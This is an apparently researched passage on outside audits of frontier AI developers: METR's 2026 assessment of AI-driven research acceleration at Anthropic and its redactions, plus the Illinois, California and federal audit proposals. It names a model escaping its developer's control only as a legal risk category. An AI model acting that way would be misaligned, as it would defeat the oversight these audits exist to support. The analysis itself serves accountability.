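The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That explanation no longer fits the data once the internal models are added to the chart.

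METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that guess, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be multiplying the company's pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it is true, it doesn't mean that Anthropic builds better models 12 times faster, because experiments also take computing time. If an experiment used to need five days of programming and five days of computing, making the programming 12 times faster would cut the total from ten days to about 5.4, making the experiment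 only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers mentioned "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Readers have to take this finding largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

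### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models.

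In 2025 Anthropic made only small redactions, and METR defended them. A year later METR had access to far more material, but a smaller share of the important evidence was made public. Anthropic's reason for withholding details was that they could help other developers go faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

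Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. The argument is plausible, and even people who care only about safety have some reason to accept it, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would be bad while labs are racing each other. But outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is sensitive in this way.

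The full report can also go to selected readers without being published. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give it to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a redacted version for everyone else. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to read the full assessment, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Anthropic's factor of two

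METR's assessment was directly relevant to a promise Anthropic had made. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for what it calls "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the threshold as a factor of two.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. It rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but less confidently than before because its best tests had become too easy for its models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

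METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

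METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the larger assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was less tentative, writing in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

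Even with all the evidence, an auditor would find it hard to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. By METR's rough figures, Anthropic's total pace had doubled by October, but AI itself had multiplied it by only about 1.7. The answer would depend on which of these the auditor measured, and each figure is uncertain by more than the difference between them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

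Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) help show how much METR's access had grown. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so the scale isn't an entirely independent measure of METR's work.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. The paper, published in January 2026, describes this level as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's claims and a broader review of risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

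At the levels above that, auditors take even less for granted and examine all the relevant systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and both would need new technology and new arrangements between companies and auditors.

The 2025 pilot review belongs at AAL-1 because METR mostly had to trust Anthropic's answers, although it read Anthropic's case and asked good questions. The two reviews of Opus 4.6 also belong there, but METR relied less on Anthropic in those because it ran its own tests.

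The November assessment is harder to classify, but it is best described as AAL-2 access for a narrow purpose. It covered the whole company's rate of progress and used the kinds of evidence that Brundage and colleagues want, including staff interviews and data on computing power. But it addressed only one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit should consider company-level risks more generally. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The assessment could not have ruled out deception, because METR might never have known if Anthropic had left an unusually strong model out of its records.

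### Right about the model, wrong about the company

The reviews of Opus 4.6 also show how an abstraction error could happen. In May 2026, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. By then Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had tested an early version of it in March. Someone who took the May review to mean that Anthropic's AI posed very little risk would have been applying a sound finding about Opus 4.6 to a different model.

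METR avoided this error by limiting its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. But the people who most need a short answer, such as ministers and investors, are the most likely to drop a qualification like that. The risk is greater for automated R&D than for most subjects, because the model that matters most is the one Anthropic's researchers are using, which may be months from release.

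An auditor can reduce the problem by starting with the company instead of the model. For example, they could ask for a list of every model employees can use, find the most capable one, and then check whether the risk report covers it.

### Checking Anthropic's work and repeating it

A reviewer can check the evidence and reasoning behind a developer's assessment, or test its conclusion by other methods. In its reviews of the risk reports, METR mostly checked evidence and reasoning, which is how it found the missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR could have tested the survey's conclusion independently by timing employees on similar tasks with and without the model. This might have shown that the survey was misleading even with every answer counted correctly.

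Confirmation takes much less work and lets a small team cover a long report, but the reviewer tends to stick to the questions the company chose. METR partly avoided this in May, when it noticed that the report had left out the effects of partial automation.

In the November assessment, METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but most of the data came from Anthropic. If Anthropic's benchmark scores were wrong, METR's analysis would be wrong too, however careful it was. The comparison that included other developers' models depended least on Anthropic, and it gave an estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9. That is a reason to take the lower half of METR's range seriously, though it doesn't show that 1.4 is correct.

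### Are these reviews audits?

METR's reviews have much of what an audit needs, including an outside reviewer, a large body of evidence and a written conclusion. They are weakest on criteria, because Anthropic wrote the claims, the policy behind them and the terms in which it described the risk.

A company can write its own claims in an ordinary attestation engagement too, but the accountants' standard requires criteria that are neutral and reliable enough for different auditors to apply in the same way. "Very low but not negligible" doesn't meet that standard, because one reviewer might think a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe fits those words and another might find it shockingly high. METR added its own questions about whether the information was adequate and the reasoning sound. These are reasonable tests of a report, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk.

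The review of the August report comes closest to an audit. METR had a public claim, a private document to compare it with and a numerical threshold. It found that the public wording gave a less accurate picture than the private wording. Nobody could have discovered this from outside the company or by testing a model. The longer assessment published with the review is more like a model evaluation of a whole company, since it measures a rate of progress without defining what rate would be too high.

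In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies' claims about keeping control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra says outsiders should investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, finding new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own opinion without trusting the investigator's judgement. Cotra presents this as a personal view, not METR's.

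Cotra thinks METR got fairly close to this in its August report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The assessment of Anthropic fell well short because of the redactions. Cotra's argument is a reason to do more investigations like these, but it isn't a reason to give up on criteria. If enough companies publish detailed evidence about how they manage a risk, it becomes possible to write a standard auditors can use.

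### METR's independence

The plan to place METR inside Anthropic came from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In September 2026 he proposed that every frontier developer accept a permanent team of outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

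Gyges also thinks METR is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to stay off the audit.

The November assessment, which came out seven weeks later, supports Gyges on some points. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR handled this properly by disclosing it and having a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. But the episode shows how small the field is, and why Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. The cancelled check on computing power is more troubling. A bank can't tell its supervisor to stop looking at something, because the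 supervisor's powers come from the law.

Other evidence counts against Gyges's view. Although METR could not make Anthropic do anything, it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions and published findings that could embarrass the company. It found that Anthropic's case on automated R&D was inadequate and that Anthropic's August report may have missed a crossed threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have been less critical.

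METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Financial conflicts of interest are therefore a smaller problem than in most reviews that companies commission. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, but operational independence is harder for a team that uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and data. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

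Anthropic has also begun working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so METR may not stay its main reviewer. More evaluators would bring more expertise, and they could check one another's findings if they studied the same questions. But having more of them would also make it easier for Anthropic to favour the most lenient one. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

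It would help if someone other than Anthropic's managers ordered the reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern the company, can already request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted with some disapproval in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

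## Illinois's audit law and other 2026 rules for frontier developers

METR could review Anthropic only because Anthropic allowed it to. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The state senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

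Illinois was the third state to pass a broad law on frontier AI, after California and New York, and the first to require audits. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with a list of duties, chiefly to follow a safety document that the company wrote. This is narrower than a safety audit of the models, although Morrison Foerster's law firm note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the audits "safety audits of frontier AI models" and the Washington Examiner headline *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* uses much the same phrase.

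### Who the Illinois act covers

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take nearly four months to reach that total. A company that trains such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need an audit, so a start-up that used investors' money to train a dangerous model before it had much revenue would not need one.

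The act is also limited to "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An auditor under the act would therefore have no reason to examine whether a chatbot treats loan applicants unfairly.

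The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing a statement with the state that identifies the company and its main owners. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor.

### What the auditor examines

A frontier AI framework is the document in which a company explains how it manages catastrophic risks. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must publish the framework and comply with it.

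The auditor then has to determine whether the company "has substantially complied" with this whole section of the act, which requires checking that it:

- published a framework that covers all ten subjects, and reviewed it at least once a year
- did what the framework promises
- published a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk
- sent the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months
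- made no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

In the report, the auditor must explain any material departures from these duties, recommend ways to improve compliance and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must also list the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and information they used. Staufer and colleagues found that published AI evaluations often left out details like these, so the audit reports should at least be easier to judge than those evaluations.

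The act doesn't specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which leaves the auditor and client some room to decide how much testing is enough.

### Access, independence and penalties

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require auditors to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions for documents that could help someone steal a model. But auditors normally keep their evidence so that others can check their work, and a ban on copying would make a careless audit harder to detect.

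The act mentions access to materials but not to people or computer systems, so an auditor who wants to interview an engineer or test a model might have to persuade the company that the act requires it to allow this.

The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Unlike the European rules under which BDO audited X, the act doesn't explicitly ban a company from hiring a firm that recently sold it related services. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing power of the kind METR accepts would count.

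Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and why. It must keep the full version for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.

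The act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. But it exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some of them.

A company that fails to get an audit or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The audit rule covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for them. Most developers would probably worry more about publishing a bad report than about the fine.

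### Keeping every promise in a weak framework

Suppose a developer makes four promises about biological weapons in its framework. Before each release, staff will give the model 50 multiple-choice questions on the subject. If the model gets at least 48 right, the company will add safeguards. An outside expert will spend a day reviewing the results, and the chief scientist will sign off on them.

The next model gets 46 right, and the company releases it without extra safeguards. The auditor finds the test records, the expert's notes and the chief scientist's signature. If the rest of the company's work is in order, the auditor should report that the company has substantially complied. Yet a model that scores 92% on such a test may know enough to help someone make a weapon. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether the model could guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

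A second, more careful developer adds safeguards at 30 correct answers and promises to repeat the test every month after release, but it misses two months because staff leave. Its auditor may have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Someone who read only the two audit conclusions would probably think the first developer was safer. The second developer would also have learned that ambitious promises are risky, and might drop the monthly test from next year's framework.

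The auditor has some ways to challenge a weak framework. A framework that omits any of the ten subjects doesn't comply. If the first company claimed that its test proved the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, the auditor could report the claim as misleading. The framework is also public, so outside experts could criticise the threshold of 48 if the company had included that detail. A company that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to remove a promise quietly.

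None of this gives the auditor a standard for judging whether the safeguards are good enough. The act directly requires an audit of whether the company follows its framework, addresses the framework's adequacy only in limited ways, and doesn't require the auditor to determine whether any model is safe. The audit still has the independence, evidence and stated criteria of an AI audit, although the company writes many of the criteria itself, as METR's management did with the controls in its SOC 2 report.

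### What California's SB 53 leaves unverified

Illinois took much of its law, including definitions and thresholds, from California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53, which California passed in 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework and report on their models, but not to hire an auditor. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), laws of this kind rely on documents that developers write and on developers' own reports of whether they have complied.

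A company can report under SB 53 that it tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks and found little risk. No independent auditor has to confirm that the test took place, that the company tested the version it released, or that it didn't leave out a more worrying result. METR found a gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which shows that a careful outsider with access can find omissions that readers of the public document can't.

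*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of California's SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. This produces evidence for later laws without locking in today's methods. But officials who check only some claims need to know which ones to doubt, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

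### Deciding who may audit

In 2026 California and Virginia worked on the supply of auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the three measures. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, so it is not neutral.

- **California's SB 813** has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would check AI developers.
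- **California's AB 1405** creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- **Virginia's HB 797** directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Illinois, by contrast, has created demand for audits without a register or a licence. The two states' measures could work well together if California's standards are ready when Illinois companies start looking for auditors. A register alone wouldn't do much for quality, because it doesn't show whether the auditors on it are competent. Its main advantage is that a regulator can remove a bad auditor from it. New York City can't do this under Local Law 144 because it keeps no list of approved auditors.

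Under AB 1405, the definition of an AI audit also has legal consequences. Researchers have used the word "audit" for newspaper investigations, academic experiments and tests by a developer's own staff. If California applied the ban to all of these, it could discourage some of the most independent work, but a firm could avoid registering by selling an "assessment" if the ban covered only work labeled an audit.

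California lawmakers have since gone further with a bill to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in early December. Anthropic already gives METR this kind of access voluntarily. A law could stop a company from withdrawing that access after an unwelcome finding.

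### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. By September it was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that OpenAI had supported state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside reviews.

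The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two separate reviews. One is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The other is an "assessment" by an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, of whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal assessment |
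|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Does the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the framework adequate? | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Does the reviewer need a licence? | No | No | Yes |
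| How often? | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |

A company with revenue of $3 billion and AI spending of $8 billion over three years would need the compliance audit but not the assessment. A company of that size could therefore pass its audit with the weak framework in the earlier example.

At the biggest companies, the verifier would follow a strict timetable:

1. It sends each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company can't sit on bad news.
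2. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The verifier must also send a new report within seven days if it determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained a new ability. Brundage and colleagues wanted audit findings to expire in roughly this way. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

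The bill is also stronger than the Illinois act on access and secrecy. Reviewers would have a right to see staff and systems as well as documents. Commerce officials and the attorney general could obtain the verifier's unredacted report, and officials could have the department review redactions they thought excessive. Under these rules, officials could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

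### Judging whether safeguards are adequate

The verifier's criterion is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. One way to apply the test is to compare the benefits, *B*, with the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, multiplied by the harm it would do, *H*:

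acceptable if *B* > *p* × *H*

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The model passes if the chance of the catastrophe is below 2%. A verifier who puts the chance at 1% would approve the safeguards, and one who puts it at 4% would reject them. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities precisely enough to settle the disagreement.

The formula also allows more danger from a more useful model. If the benefits rose to $100 billion, a 9% chance of the same catastrophe would be acceptable. Many people would reject that risk, especially if the company's customers received the benefits and everyone else shared the danger.

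Before getting a licence under the bill, a verifier must submit the tests and measures it plans to use, and the Commerce Department must find them adequate. This gives verifiers more freedom than the Illinois auditor, who has to work largely from the company's own promises, but two licensed verifiers could use different methods and reach different verdicts on the same company.

A verifier can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, it loses its independence, or models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. It has a defence if it identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the company didn't make. These rules should discourage lenient reports, but they might also lead verifiers to protect themselves by listing every flaw they can think of, which would bury the important ones.

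The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The person suing would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take on work in which one missed problem could bankrupt them. But fear of being sued also makes auditors careful, and the bill would instead rely mostly on licensing to do that.

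If Congress passed the bill, it could displace Illinois's audit requirement before the requirement had much of a track record. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, including audits, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Illinois already allows a company to comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

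### The White House accord

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported on 29 September that the Trump administration has preferred agreements with companies to regulation. The voluntary accord published that day covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

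The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

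The companies therefore must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for finishing the standards the auditors might use as criteria. An auditor could start with existing policies or outside standards, but would need to agree on the criteria before judging anything. Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor, check for conflicts of interest and settle what the auditor may see.

There is no deadline for completing the audit, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the report two years later and still have met the published deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", so a company that missed the date would mainly risk embarrassment. But the accord could bring auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires it, and the first contracts may influence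 what later auditors expect.

### The arguments for mandatory audits

The main argument for a mandate is that voluntary reviews depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence and cancel a planned check, and a less willing company could refuse a review altogether. A mandate would also keep secretive companies from avoiding the expense and risk of bad publicity that competitors take on when they volunteer for an audit.

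The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside reviewers could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring a wider range of expertise. The Transparency Coalition compares them to financial auditors, who put their reputation at risk when they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also shows that this risk doesn't always deter auditors, since Andersen approved the accounts anyway.

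### Too few auditors

Illinois requires auditors to have access to experts in frontier AI safety, and many of those experts work for the companies that need auditing. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Auditing the six companies in the White House accord with a team of that size for each, working all year, would take 15 people, which is half of METR's staff of about 30, and broader audits would take more.

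CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points to the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 as a precedent. Passed after the stock market crash of 1929, they helped to build an auditing profession with rules on independence and method and a named partner to sign each report. The column argues that Congress decided "who was qualified to look", not which companies were sound. On this view, a legal requirement creates enough demand to make training auditors worthwhile.

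This is a good reason to expect more auditors eventually, but a weaker one to expect enough by January 2028. Accountants in 1933 had long-established methods of keeping and checking books. Illinois has also specified much less than the securities laws did about who is qualified. The FRONTIER Act would do more to address the shortage. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, and Congress's audit office would report every year on how many licensed verifiers there were and whether they could meet demand.

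### Immature standards and box-ticking

A second objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The best-known American guide, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, is voluntary and under revision. An Illinois auditor can find "generally accepted auditing standards" for planning, evidence and independence, but none that specify how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

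Supporters can reply that much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on solving these problems. An auditor can determine whether a company ran the tests it promised, tested the right version and gave its safety staff the authority it described. Waiting for perfect standards would also delay the experience people need to write them, and SB 813's working groups would have more evidence to draw on after a few audits.

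But box-ticking becomes more likely when auditors are limited to what they can check easily. A company could write a framework full of meetings, forms and sign-offs, then pay an auditor each year to confirm that they exist. Under New York City's bias audit rules, employers can meet the legal requirement without telling applicants very much. An auditor can reduce the problem by testing whether the controls work, as in a SOC 2 Type 2 report, but can't fix a framework in which the company commits to too little.

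Giving auditors more discretion to judge adequacy would address that weakness, but it would also mean relying more on immature methods and scarce experts. The FRONTIER Act would start the two reviews at different times to manage this tradeoff. Compliance audits would begin about a year after the bill became law, and adequacy assessments a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the adequacy assessments would never begin.
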